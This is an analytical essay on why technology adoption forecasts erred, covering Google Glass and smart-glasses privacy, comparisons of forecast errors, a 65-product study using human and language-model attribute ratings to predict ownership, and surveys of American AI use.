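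Google never disclosed its sales of Glass, according to NDTV's *Google to Stop Consumer Sales of Glass to Redesign Device*. CIO's *No, Google Glass isn't dead* (2014) mentions "more than 10,000 people" who had paid $1,500, while bad.technology's *Google Glass Consumer Programme Ends* puts sales at about 8,000. Consumers could buy Glass until 19 January 2015, according to DW's *Google to stop consumer sales of Glass* (2015). We can't calculate an error ratio for BI Intelligence's 2018 forecast of 21 million, because Google sold no Glass to consumers that year, but the forecast is about 2,100 times the roughly 10,000 sold in total before the withdrawal.

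That comparison is a little unfair. BI Intelligence expected the price to fall to about $600 within two years and considered price the most important influence on sales. But Google postponed the mass-market release and never offered consumers a $600 Glass. Sales of a $1,500 prototype are poor evidence of how many people would have bought a mass-market version at $600.

An earlier forecast is harder to score. In 2011 Mike Liebhold of the Institute for the Future predicted that the tracking technology in augmented reality glasses, which overlay information on the wearer's view, would be mature by 2020. Lavenda, in *My Prediction for Technology in 2020*, counts this as a miss because the technology had found only niche uses. But the technology could have matured on time even if few people wanted to wear the glasses.

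Forecasters knew that other people might object. BI Intelligence listed "cultural barriers" and expected them to prevent truly explosive growth, but assumed that Google would gradually remove them. AT&T's Molnar had made a similar assumption about videophone users' worries. An IHS analyst quoted in Electronics360's *Smart Glass Shipments Set to Surge* (2013) thought success would depend mainly on applications. After sales ended, Nitin Bhas, who wrote Juniper's forecast, said in Reseller News' *So, has Google ended sales of its Google Glass eyewear?* that Google had promised a lot "despite a number of social and legal barriers".

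### How bystanders reduce demand

A person who dislikes video calls can switch off the camera, but a stranger on a train can't switch off someone else's glasses. The stranger can stare, complain, move away or ask the staff to intervene. The cost of these reactions to the wearer is roughly:

$$\text{daily cost} = n \times d \times r \times c$$

Here *n* is the number of people the wearer comes close to in a day, *d* is the share of them who notice the camera, *r* is the share of those who react, and *c* is what the wearer would pay to avoid one reaction. Suppose that *n* is 50, *r* is 10% and *c* is $1:

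| | Conspicuous glasses | Ordinary-looking glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who notice | 60% | 5% |
| Reactions | 3 a day | 1 every four days |
| Cost to the wearer | $90 a month | $7.50 a month |

If the glasses are otherwise worth $30 a month more to this person than they cost, only the ordinary-looking pair is worth wearing. Bystanders dislike the camera equally with either pair. A survey of likely buyers might measure the $30, but respondents who have never worn a camera in public can only guess at the other drawbacks, and the survey leaves out bystanders.

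Bans on smart glasses can become more likely as sales grow. A legislature has little reason to act against 10,000 pairs but may act against 10 million. Each new owner can therefore make the glasses less useful to the others, the reverse of a network effect. Wider use could also make bans less likely if people got used to the glasses.

### What bystanders thought in 2013

*In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014) reports interviews with 31 customers in Seattle cafés. In spring and summer 2013, one researcher sat in the cafés wearing mock glasses with a camera that didn't work, while another interviewed people nearby. Sixteen were indifferent to the glasses, twelve reacted negatively and one reacted positively. Seventeen wanted wearers to ask permission before recording them, and twelve were interested in a device that would block recording. Eleven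 had not noticed the glasses, even though the researchers favoured people who seemed likely to have seen them.

Denning and colleagues treat these counts as rough, and Seattle has an unusual number of technology companies. Most of the customers were not hostile, but a hostile minority can be enough to discourage a wearer. If 39% of people mind, as in this sample, and ten strangers notice the glasses, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of them minds. Most people who mind will probably keep quiet, but the wearer can't tell which of them will object aloud.

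Some bystanders did react. Steve Mann, a researcher who had long worn cameras in public, reported that an employee of a Paris McDonald's assaulted him in 2012 because of his device. Critics called Glass wearers "Glassholes", according to Newcomb's history of the product, *From 'Glassholes' to Privacy Issues* (2015). Bars and cinemas banned Glass, according to bad.technology. Bentley University's *Case Google Glass Finding Success Through Failure* reports that businesses worried about people recording films and casino games. Cinemas and casinos had their own reasons to keep cameras out, so their rules don't necessarily reflect what customers wanted.

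Potential buyers shared some of the bystanders' concerns. In a survey described in The Conversation's *Google Glass finally cracks*, 72% of respondents said they would not wear Glass because of privacy concerns, which included other people recording them without their knowledge. In another survey, only 2% said they were likely to buy smart glasses in 2015. Even that share could have led to a forecast that was too high. If the respondents represented American adults, 2% would be about 5 million buyers, more than twice the 2.17 million pairs in IHS's high case for the whole world that year.

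### Other reasons for Glass's failure

Glass had enough other problems to explain its failure without bystanders' objections. It cost $1,500, looked odd and had a short battery life. Bentley University describes it as clumsy and full of bugs, and argues that Google built it before identifying a problem for it to solve. Phones could already take photographs, give directions and show messages. ABI Research's *Smart Glasses Set for Significant Enterprise, Not Consumer, Adoption in 2015* judged the case for general-purpose consumer glasses weak, and saw more promise in specific tasks at work, such as getting help from a remote expert.

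Software developers' decisions mostly support these explanations. In late 2014, Reuters contacted 16 companies that made Glass apps. Nine had stopped work, mostly because of the device's limitations or a lack of customers, and three more had switched to business products (Fortune's *Google Glass future clouded as some early believers lose faith* (2014)). But bystanders' reactions may have been one reason customers were scarce.

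The switch to business use doesn't help tell the explanations apart either, because a warehouse worker has a specific task for the glasses, and colleagues know about the camera and work under the employer's rules. Glass's odd look also fits both explanations, since it put off buyers who cared about fashion and alerted everyone nearby to the camera.

### The second wave

In 2023 Meta and EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban, released the Ray-Ban Meta glasses. They cost about $300, a fifth of the price of Glass, and looked like ordinary Ray-Bans. They had no screen, but the owner could take photos and videos, listen to music, make calls and ask an AI assistant questions, including about things in view. With the electronics off, they worked as sunglasses or prescription glasses, so owners had a reason to wear them even if they seldom used the new functions.

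The research firm Omdia estimates that companies shipped 4.2 million pairs of AI glasses in the first half of 2026, up 127% from about 1.85 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). Meta shipped 3.4 million of the 2026 total, leaving about 0.8 million for rivals including Xiaomi, RayNeo and Rokid. Google plans to return to the market with new glasses by the end of 2026.

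If the second half of 2026 only matches the first, the year's total will be 8.4 million. IHS's forecast of 6.6 million for 2016 would then have been about ten years early, and Juniper's forecast of 10 million for 2018 at least eight years early. The whole market is still well short of the 21 million that BI Intelligence forecast for Glass alone. Forecasters were also partly wrong about the form of the product, because they expected smart glasses to have a screen, as Glass did, and most consumer models today don't.

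Forecasts for the next few years depend heavily on which recent growth rate continues. EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearables rose by only 20% in the third quarter of 2026, to €486 million. Starting from 8.4 million pairs in 2026, growth of 20% a year would give 12 million in 2028, while 127% would give 43 million. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm IDC of 2.75 million pairs for China alone in 2025. IDC probably counts products that Omdia leaves out, since Omdia's figure for all of Meta's rivals worldwide is only 0.8 million in half a year.

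Investors have worried about both privacy and sales. KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* reports that EssilorLuxottica's share price had nearly halved in a year and that sales of the Meta glasses had slowed. But the slowdown is weak evidence that bystanders' objections were deterring buyers. The 20% figure measures revenue, not the number of pairs sold, and includes hearing devices. Some customers may have been waiting for the third generation of Ray-Ban Meta, which EssilorLuxottica (2026) announced on 24 September, a week before the quarter ended.

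The second wave of smart glasses rules out one explanation of Glass's failure, that people's dislike of face-worn cameras is enough by itself to keep sales tiny. It can't show how much that dislike mattered in 2014, because the price, appearance and functions all changed between Glass and the second wave.

### The objections persist

Wang and colleagues surveyed 293 bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers in China about six situations, from a street to a gym. Depending on the situation, 65 to 90% of bystanders said they would do something to protect themselves. The most common response was to avoid the camera, which would inconvenience the wearer little. Between 26 and 51% said they would ask the wearer to stop recording. These are stated intentions, and people can act on them only if they notice the camera.

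The Chinese survey gives little support to BI Intelligence's assumption that such barriers would gradually fall. Wearers who were more familiar with smart glasses were less concerned about privacy, but bystanders were about equally concerned however familiar they were. Respondents took the survey only once, so it can't show whether individuals change their minds over time.

In January 2026, 67% of 2,128 adults surveyed in France thought smart glasses put privacy at risk, according to *Smart glasses* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection regulator. Forrester had earlier found that about half of consumers had privacy concerns about Google Glass. The surveys differ too much to show that concern has grown, but it clearly persists.

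Meta's glasses have a small light that is meant to show when the camera is recording. Hamburg's data protection regulator tested it and found it practically invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight (PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026)). On the second-generation model, the light doesn't come on when the wearer asks the assistant about the surroundings. Some stickers and paints hide the light without triggering the safeguard that should disable the camera. Only 41% of the bystanders and 35% of the wearers in the Chinese survey thought such lights were sufficient.

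In June 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the magazine WIRED reported that users could activate facial recognition software in Meta's system to identify people the glasses' camera had previously captured. Meta then changed the software. Hamburg's investigators found database tables for faces but no sign that facial recognition was running. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Smart glasses* (2026) also cites reports that content reviewers had seen intimate footage from smart glasses.

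Governments are now considering restrictions. On 5 October 2026, Norway's government said it would propose a temporary ban in places such as schools, health facilities and gyms with changing rooms, and possibly in parks, beaches and shopping centres (ABC News' *Privacy concerns put smart glasses under scrutiny as Norway seeks temporary ban* (2026)). Eight days later, the European Data Protection Board recommended more noticeable lights or sounds on the glasses. Some courts and exam halls already restrict them. But California's governor vetoed a bill to penalise secret recording with the glasses in places such as changing rooms and doctors' offices. The privacy group NOYB also points out in *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns* that rules are hard to enforce when nobody knows who the wearer is.

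### Why norms are not a fixed barrier

Someone who concluded from Glass that the public would never tolerate cameras on faces would have badly underestimated sales in 2026. Those sales don't show that the public has accepted the cameras, because ordinary-looking frames made them harder to notice and so gave bystanders fewer chances to object. Forecasters therefore need to estimate separately how many people object to the cameras, how many will notice them, and what those people can do about them.

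New rules could change the last two quickly. In the earlier example, a light or sound that raised the share of people who notice from 5% to 60% would increase the wearer's cost from $7.50 to $90 a month. Requiring a clear signal could then reduce demand more than a ban in a few places would. But it could also increase demand if people who trusted the signal stopped worrying about glasses that weren't recording.

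Banning smart glasses in particular places would probably reduce use more than ownership. The bans would be a greater nuisance for people whose smart glasses have prescription lenses, because they would have to carry a second pair. If Norway's parliament passes the ban, researchers could estimate its effect on demand by comparing sales and hours of use in Norway with those in Sweden and Denmark, before and after it takes effect. This would give a better estimate than asking likely buyers.

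## Which factors predicted the errors

None of the factors in the five cases cleanly separates the forecasts that were too high from those that were too low. Social norms hindered only products that forecasters overestimated. Trust, security, infrastructure and falling prices appear with errors in both directions. Researchers who scored much larger collections of forecasts mostly compared forecasting methods. A 2026 study of 65 products tests whether product attributes predict how many people own a product, not how wrong earlier forecasts were.

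### The forecasts side by side

The table marks a factor as an obstacle or a spur if people could see it working that way when the forecast was made or soon after. A dash means the factor played no clear part. Trust includes privacy worries, and "other users" includes a product's need for enough customers to attract app developers or to fill a delivery route.

| Forecast | Error ratio | Social norms | Trust | Security | Infrastructure | Price trend | Other users |
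|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picturephones in 1980 (AT&T) | 2,000 | obstacle | – | – | obstacle | spur | obstacle |
| Google Glass sales in 2018 (BI Intelligence) | too high | obstacle | obstacle | – | – | spur | – |
| Smart devices per affluent home in 2022 (Gartner) | about 17 | – | obstacle | obstacle | obstacle | spur | – |
| Windows Phone's share in 2015 (Gartner) | 10 | – | – | – | – | – | obstacle |
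| Online groceries in 2003 (Forrester) | 2.9 | – | obstacle | – | obstacle | – | obstacle |
| Online shopping in 2005 (Forrester, 2000) | 1.52 | – | obstacle | obstacle | spur | – | – |
| Online shopping in 2003 (Forrester, 1998) | 0.95 | – | obstacle | obstacle | spur | – | – |
| North American smart homes in 2019 (Berg Insight) | 0.89 | – | obstacle | obstacle | obstacle | spur | – |
| Smartphones in 2015 (Gartner) | 0.8 | – | – | – | spur | spur | spur |
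| Mobile phones worldwide in 2000 (ITU, 1995) | 0.37 | – | – | – | spur | spur | – |
| Online shopping in 1998 (Forrester, 1995) | 0.30 | – | obstacle | obstacle | spur | – | – |
| American mobile phones in 2000 (about 1980) | 0.008 | – | – | – | obstacle | obstacle | – |

Social norms were a visible obstacle for the Picturephone and Google Glass, and the forecasts for both were far too high. But both products pointed a camera at someone, so the pattern may have more to do with cameras than with norms in general.

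Forecasts also tended to be too high for products that needed many users but had few. Picturephone owners had almost nobody to call, Windows Phone had too few users to attract developers, and online grocers had too few customers on each street to deliver cheaply. Smartphones as a whole had a large market, which attracted apps and encouraged adoption, and Gartner's forecast for them was somewhat low.

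Forrester's forecasts of online shopping went from far too low to too high within five years, although distrust and fear of card theft were obstacles throughout. Berg Insight's and Gartner's smart home forecasts also faced the same obstacles as each other, but Berg's was 11% too low and Gartner's was about 17 times too high. They differed mainly because Berg counted homes with at least one device, while Gartner counted devices per home.

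Infrastructure was poor in the cases with the largest overforecast and the largest underforecast. The Picturephone's network never grew beyond a few cities, while mobile operators got the capacity they lacked in 1980. The difference between the price a forecaster expects and the price buyers end up paying also matters for the error. AT&T, BI Intelligence and Gartner all expected lower costs and forecast too much adoption. Around 1980, AT&T expected the cost per mobile user to rise, and the forecast from that time was far too low.

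### Lower adoption is not the same as a larger error

Distrust can predict the error only if forecasters tend to misjudge it in the same direction. If 10 million households would buy the cooking machine if they trusted it, and distrust will stop half of them, a forecaster who allows for this predicts 5 million, and the error ratio is 1. One who expects the distrust to vanish predicts 10 million, a ratio of 2. One who expects it to stop three quarters of them predicts 2.5 million, a ratio of 0.5. Distrust has the same effect on sales in all three cases, and the ratios differ because the forecasters judged that effect differently.

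AT&T with the Picturephone, BI Intelligence with Glass, Forrester with online groceries and Gartner with the smart home all knew about the main obstacles, but expected them to fade or to matter less than they did. Still, expecting an obstacle to fade is not always a mistake. Forrester also did this in its 1998 forecast of online shopping, which was about right. Early mobile phone forecasters seem to have treated high prices and scarce radio channels as lasting, and their forecasts were far too low.

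Whether an obstacle to adoption lasts may depend on who can remove it. Engineers and regulators could make mobile calls cheaper, and card companies could cover losses from fraud, but AT&T could not make people enjoy being seen on the Picturephone, and Google could not make strangers welcome the camera on Glass. This explanation fits the cases fairly well, but it was devised after the outcomes were known, so those outcomes can't test it.

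### Why five products can't settle it

With only five products, a factor that has no effect can easily appear to explain all the errors. Suppose forecasters overestimated three products and underestimated two, and an irrelevant factor is equally likely to be present or absent for each. The chance that this factor perfectly separates the overestimates from the underestimates is 2 in 32, or about 6%. With six independent factors of this kind, the chance that at least one does so is about 32%.

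The twelve rows in the table are not independent tests. Three are one firm's forecasts for one market, and Google Glass and the Picturephone both had a camera, a high price and an overconfident seller. The five products are also unusually famous, so they don't show how often each factor accompanies an accurate forecast.

Hindsight affects the entries in the table too. Because Glass failed, people remember that its wearers annoyed strangers. If the mobile phone had failed, writers would probably now blame the embarrassment of talking aloud on a train, and the last row would list an obstacle under social norms. A fairer test would start with a list of old forecasts chosen without regard to their accuracy. People who didn't know the outcomes would rate the obstacles from documents of the time, and researchers would then compare the ratings with the errors. None of the large studies of forecasting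 accuracy did this.

### What larger collections of forecasts show

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, sorted the 100 innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. All five products in the cases belong to computing and communication, yet some of the forecasts for them were badly wrong. Both can be true because Albright's panel judged whether an innovation had appeared, not how many people bought it.

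The panel's judgements were also fairly loose. Muehlhauser reports that the eight experts rated each forecast on a scale from "Bingo" to "What?" and differed greatly in how many they thought had come true. They agreed most on plainly worded forecasts, such as direct broadcasts from satellites to homes.

Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast, and only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate if they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods, or if they covered a shorter period. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best for predicting when. The other seven attributes included the technology's maturity and complexity, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology*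 (2026). The study didn't test norms, trust, security or price, so it doesn't show whether they matter.

Fye and colleagues, like Albright, found that forecasts about computers did better than most, but could not explain why from their data. New Space Economy suggests that forecasters have more data to extrapolate for such technologies, for example on processor performance. Such data would help them predict a device's speed or price, but would help much less in predicting how many people will want one.

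The cases only partly fit the finding that forecasts are more accurate over shorter horizons. Forecasts of American mobile phone adoption in 2000 improved as the year approached, but Forrester's forecasts of online shopping in 2003 became less accurate.

Mullins repeated the exercise for horizons of ten years or more, using 435 forecasts that researchers could check and a margin of 30% of the horizon for each date:

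| Method | Forecasts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Almost all of the expert forecasts came from a single report published in 1964, so this is weaker evidence against relying on experts than it appears. The quantitative forecasts came from three documents with success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%, which differ more than the rates of the best and worst methods in the table. The documents also covered different subjects, including space technology, city populations and farming, so a method could score well because its subject was easy to forecast.

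Success rates in this study barely varied with the forecast horizon. They were 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the allowed margin of error grew with the horizon, so a thirty-year forecast could miss by nine years and still count as a success. Similar success rates therefore don't mean that long-range forecasts predicted dates as accurately as short-range ones.

Mullins's test does not support the study's conclusion that every method beat random guessing. In the sample used for that test, expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, compared with a benchmark of 21% for a random guess. The test showed only that 17% was not significantly worse than 21%. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, found its benchmark unconvincing. He adds that hardly any research of this kind can identify what made a forecast accurate, because nobody assigned methods to forecasters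 at random.

Finally, Mullins looked for a combination of attributes that explained at least 80% of the variation in accuracy and found none. That threshold is high, so weaker relationships could exist and still be useful to a forecaster.

### Attributes that people see in a product

Other research looks at the product instead of the forecast. The sociologist Everett Rogers proposed that adoption depends on how people perceive five attributes of an innovation: its advantage over what they already have, its complexity, its fit with their lives, how easily they can try it, and how easily they can see others using it. In 1982 Tornatzky and Klein combined the results of earlier studies of such attributes. According to Vartanova and colleagues, that synthesis largely overlaps with later theories.

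Vartanova and colleagues use UTAUT2, the second version of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, which Venkatesh, Thong and Xu published in 2012. It explains adoption by seven perceptions: usefulness, ease of use, enjoyment, the influence of other people, available support, value for money, and habit. Usefulness corresponds to Rogers's relative advantage, and ease of use is the opposite of his complexity.

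Researchers have mostly used UTAUT2 to explain why one person adopts a technology and another doesn't. A forecaster needs to know why one product spreads further than another, which can depend on different factors. For example, if everyone finds smart speakers easy to use, ease of use can't explain who buys one, but it could explain why smart speakers outsell a device that everyone finds hard to use.

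A 2024 study by Engström and co-workers tested whether usefulness, ease of use and enjoyment were related to how widely people used 26 online recommendation systems. Only usefulness was, and it accounted for 30% of the differences in use between the systems. But all 26 belonged to one category, so the result might not hold across products as different as a lock and an air fryer.

### A test on 65 products

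Vartanova and colleagues extended the comparison to 65 consumer products that reached the American market between 2002 and 2018. In spring 2022 they surveyed 678 American adults from an online panel. Respondents ticked the products they had heard of and those that someone in their household owned. Each then rated a few of the familiar ones from 1 to 7, answering three questions per attribute. They rated what people in general think of the product, so non-owners could answer too.

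The researchers later put the same questions to two language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They left out habit, which concerns how much people use a product after adopting it. The table shows how strongly each of the other six attributes correlated with ownership in 2022, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| Attribute | What the questions covered | Human ratings | Claude's ratings | In the main model? |
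|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Helps in daily life, saves time | 0.32 | 0.46 | Yes |
| Enjoyment | Fun and entertaining | 0.33 | 0.42 | Yes |
| Ease of use | Clear, easy to learn | 0.42 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Social influence | People use it if others recommend or expect it | 0.38 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Supporting conditions | People know how to use it, can get help, and have compatible products | 0.50 | 0.78 | No |
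| Value for money | Reasonable price, good value | 0.59 | 0.72 | No |

The main model combines four of the attributes with the product's age:

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = a + b_1U + b_2J + b_3E + b_4I + b_5\ln(\text{age}+1)$$

Here *s* is the share of respondents who own the product, and *U*, *J*, *E* and *I* are its ratings for usefulness, enjoyment, ease and social influence. The researchers removed one product at a time, estimated the coefficients from the other 64, and predicted ownership of the missing one. They then compared the predictions with actual ownership in 2022 and in a second survey in January 2025:

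| Basis of the prediction | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average ownership of the other products | 15.1 |
| Product age alone | 14.4 |
| Age and human ratings | 12.0 |
| Age and GPT-5.5's ratings | 7.5 |
| Age and Claude Opus 4.7's ratings | 7.1 |

Claude's ratings halved the error, and human ratings cut it by 17%. When the researchers gave each product another product's ratings, the average error rose to 14.8 points, so the improvement didn't come just from adding more variables to the equation.

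Unlike most databases of past sales, the list includes many products that few people bought. In 2022, 23 of the 65 products, including self-tying shoes and a window-cleaning robot, were each owned by fewer than 5% of respondents. But the list leaves out products that vanished so completely that nobody thought to include them.

An average error of 7.1 points is good for a smart television, which 69% of respondents owned, but poor for a rare product. The middle product on the list, the smart lock, had 8.4% ownership. If a forecaster predicted 9.7% for smart glasses and the true figure was 2.6%, the error would also be 7.1 points, but the error ratio would be 3.7. The model's errors were generally smaller for rare products, but we can't tell from an average in percentage points whether its error ratios were better than those of the forecasts in the cases.

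Ease of use had the largest weight in the equation with all three sources of ratings. If a product's predicted ownership is 10%, an ease score one standard deviation higher raises the prediction to 18% with Claude's ratings. The same increase in social influence raises it to 15%, and in either usefulness or enjoyment, to 12–13%. With human ratings, ease has only a slightly larger effect than enjoyment, raising the prediction to 15% rather than 14%.

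These weights don't show that making a product easier to use would increase its sales. Across products, the ratings for ease, social influence, supporting conditions and value for money rise and fall together, and the researchers decline to treat them as separate causes. High sales might also raise the ratings. People may call air fryers easy to use because they have seen so many of them.

### No gain in predicting change

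The attribute ratings didn't help predict how ownership would change between 2022 and 2025. Predicting no change gave an average error of 3.2 points, and a model that used only 2022 ownership and the product's age reduced this to 2.56. Adding the attributes to that model gave an error of 2.55 points with human ratings, 2.59 with Claude's and 2.61 with GPT-5.5's.

Vartanova and colleagues think three years may have been too short, because ownership of most of the products hardly changed. Among the few exceptions, ownership of air fryers rose from 53% to 66%, and of video doorbells from 25% to 37%.

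Chance differences between the two groups of respondents would also have hidden small changes. The researchers asked about the 25 products with AI features in one survey and the other 40 in another. If about 340 people answered each survey, and 20% of people own a product, the ownership estimates from two such samples would differ by about 2.5 percentage points on average, even if ownership had not changed. Much of the apparent change was therefore probably noise, which no attribute could predict. Following the same households for longer would make a better test.

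Until someone does that, the study supports using product attributes only to help distinguish products that 10% of people own from products that 50% own. Attributes haven't yet helped anyone predict which of two products with 10% ownership is about to spread quickly.

### Whether the language models already knew the answer

The models rated these products in 2026, and their training data included years of reviews and sales reports about them. The data could not have included the ownership figures themselves, because the researchers had never released them. But a model trained on text showing that air fryers are very common might rate them as easier to use and more useful for that reason.

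The social influence ratings are the most suspect. The two models' ratings correlated at 0.85 with each other, but at only 0.03 and 0.11 with the human ratings. The researchers think the models rated how widely people use a product, while the human raters thought about the people around them. If so, the models' ratings partly contain the figure they are supposed to predict. Social influence also had the second-largest weight in the model based on Claude's ratings.

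Vartanova and colleagues checked for hindsight by comparing an older and a newer version of each model on sixteen products launched in 2024 and early 2025. A newer version trained on data about how the products fared should have rated the successes higher and the failures lower than the older version did. They found no such pattern. Ratings shifted between versions, but they also shifted for the 65 older products, whose outcomes were already in both versions' training data.

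This is somewhat reassuring, but few of the sixteen products had a clear outcome that only the newer version could have information about. The check also can't cover the 65 products behind the main result. The human raters had hindsight too, since they judged products that had been on sale for at least four years, and some owned the products they rated. Even the 12.0-point error may therefore be lower than anyone could achieve before a launch.

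Researchers could get better evidence by comparing later ownership of a product with the predictions of a model trained only on text from before its launch. Surveys would also work if they had asked about ease of use and usefulness before the product went on sale.

### Infrastructure, price and trust

The study provides little evidence about the factors that stood out in the cases. Supporting conditions, the attribute closest to infrastructure, had the strongest correlation with ownership in Claude's ratings and the second strongest in the human ratings. But the researchers left it out of the main model because its three questions did not form a consistent measure and the human answers were statistically indistinguishable from those about ease of use. They also point out that help and compatible accessories become available because many people own a product, so a new product can't have them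 yet.

Adding supporting conditions back changed the error by less than the margin of uncertainty. Infrastructure may still be important, because the questions covered know-how, help and compatibility, but not the radio channels, delivery vans and consumer protection laws that mattered for mobile phones and online shopping. A forecaster could measure some infrastructure before a launch, for instance by counting the homes that already have the necessary connection.

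Value for money had the strongest correlation in the human ratings. Vartanova and colleagues left it out because it overlaps with the other attributes, and because a product that isn't on sale yet may have no price. Adding it didn't clearly improve the predictions. But the raters judged one price at one time, so the study can't show what happens when a product's price falls steeply, as it did for hand-held mobile phones.

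None of the questions covers trust, privacy or security. The questions on social influence cover whether people would use a product if others wanted them to, but not whether others would object to it, which was the problem with smart glasses.

The ownership figures are only rough evidence of whether privacy concerns limit adoption. Video doorbells and smart speakers, which put cameras and microphones in or around the home, were among the more widely owned products. Smart glasses (2.6% in 2022 and 3.5% in 2025) and nanny cameras (under 2%) were less widely owned. A camera or microphone clearly doesn't determine by itself whether a product becomes widely owned. But nanny cameras are only useful to families with small children, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of privacy concerns. If the next survey included a few questions about distrust and bystanders' objections, it would show whether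 the answers reduce the model's error on products it wasn't fitted to.

### Predictions for 2027

Vartanova and colleagues also used the model to predict ownership in 2027 of eleven products launched in 2025 and 2026. Five of them show the range:

| Product | With Claude's ratings | With GPT-5.5's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic chef's knife | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| Countertop cooking robot | 4.2% | 4.0% |
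| Humanoid home robot (1X Neo) | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Wristband that listens all the time and keeps an AI memory | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Device that blocks nearby microphones | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The cooking robot is a real counterpart to the invented cooking machine. If the prediction held for all of the roughly 130 million American households, more than 5 million would own the robot within about two years of its launch, which seems very high for such a new appliance. The youngest product used to estimate the equation had been on the market for four years in 2022, so the estimate doesn't reflect how few people own a product in its first two years. The equation also leaves out price.

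Trust seems especially relevant to the last two products in the table. The wristband records the people around its wearer, and the blocker is useful only to someone who fears being recorded. The model has no rating for either concern.

The predictions can't be scored until 2027, and a survey of the same size would be too small to score most of them. A sample of 340 people would include about two wristband owners if 0.6% of people owned one and about five if 1.4% did, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 10,000 respondents, the expected numbers would be 60 and 140, and the researchers could tell which prediction was closer.

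## How many people use AI, and what the figures can predict

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who use AI ranges from 8% to 75%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted, and some from rapid growth. Even two polls that counted the same thing five months apart aren't enough to predict whether a third or two thirds of American adults will use AI almost every day by August 2027.

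### What the American surveys counted

The highest figure, for people who have ever used generative AI, comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey about chatbots. The Census Bureau asked about whole households, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026).

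The research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked people how many days a week they used AI. Ipsos (2026) published the March results, and Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* compares them with those from August. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports on the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers Americans aged 18 to 64.

| What the researchers counted | Date | Share | Source |
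|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who have ever used generative AI | published November 2026 | about 75% | CCIA |
| Adults in a household where someone used AI in the past two months | June 2025 | 57% | USAFacts |
| Adults who used an AI service in the past week | March 2026 | about 50% | Ipsos |
| Adults who use chatbots | February 2026 | 49% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | second quarter of 2026 | 39.2% | The FRED Blog |
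| Adults who used AI on at least six days a week | August 2026 | 19% | Edelman |
| The same | March 2026 | 8% | Edelman |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | second quarter of 2026 | 6.3% | The FRED Blog |

The Census figure can be well above the share of individuals who use AI. If every household had two adults who took up AI independently, 57% of households would have a user even if only 34% of adults used AI. People who live together probably influence each other, so the individual share was likely between 34% and 57%.

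Some people also count as users because they saw AI in a product they already had. Ipsos asked people who said they had used Google's Gemini how they had used it, and 47% said they had seen an AI summary above ordinary search results. Gottfried and colleagues asked about such summaries separately, and 60% of adults said they read them, a larger share than use chatbots.

The figures differ most for daily use. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* put it at 24% of adults in February 2026. Two weeks later, the Epoch AI poll found that only 8% used AI on six or seven days a week. The results probably differ because Pew asked how often people use chatbots in general, while Ipsos asked Epoch AI's respondents on how many days they had used AI in the last week. Someone who compared Pew's figure for February with Epoch AI's for August would conclude that daily use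 had fallen from 24% to 19%, even though Epoch AI's own figure rose from 8% to 19%.

Two surveys can also report the same level of use but different rates of growth. Edison Research at SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) and Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) both put weekly AI use at 65% of adults in May 2026, up from 52%. Edison's 52% is from February 2026 and Rainie and Anderson's is from early 2025, so use grew by 13 points in three months in one series and in more than a year in the other.

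Even polls from the same organisation may not be comparable. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025) found that about 60% of respondents had used AI in the past week, compared with 50% in March 2026. This doesn't mean that use fell over the winter, because a different firm ran the earlier poll and weighted its sample to represent registered voters rather than all adults.

### Firms, workers and countries

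Allen reported that in late 2025, 18% of American firms had adopted AI, yet 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had. These figures can both be true because larger firms employ most workers. According to the trade publication TechInformed, firms with at least 50 employees make up 5% of firms and employ 73% of workers. If all of them had adopted AI, along with 14% of smaller firms, adopters would make up 18% of firms and employ about 77% of workers.

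Growth in firms' use of AI is hard to measure because the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. It had asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function. The share had reached about 10% under the old question, so much of the apparent rise to 18% came from the new wording.

Firms may also not know how their workers use AI. In the March poll, half of the people who used AI for work did so with a personal subscription or no subscription, and only a third relied on a service from their employer. That may be why Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* found almost identical use among workers in small and large businesses, although large firms are much more likely to report adopting AI.

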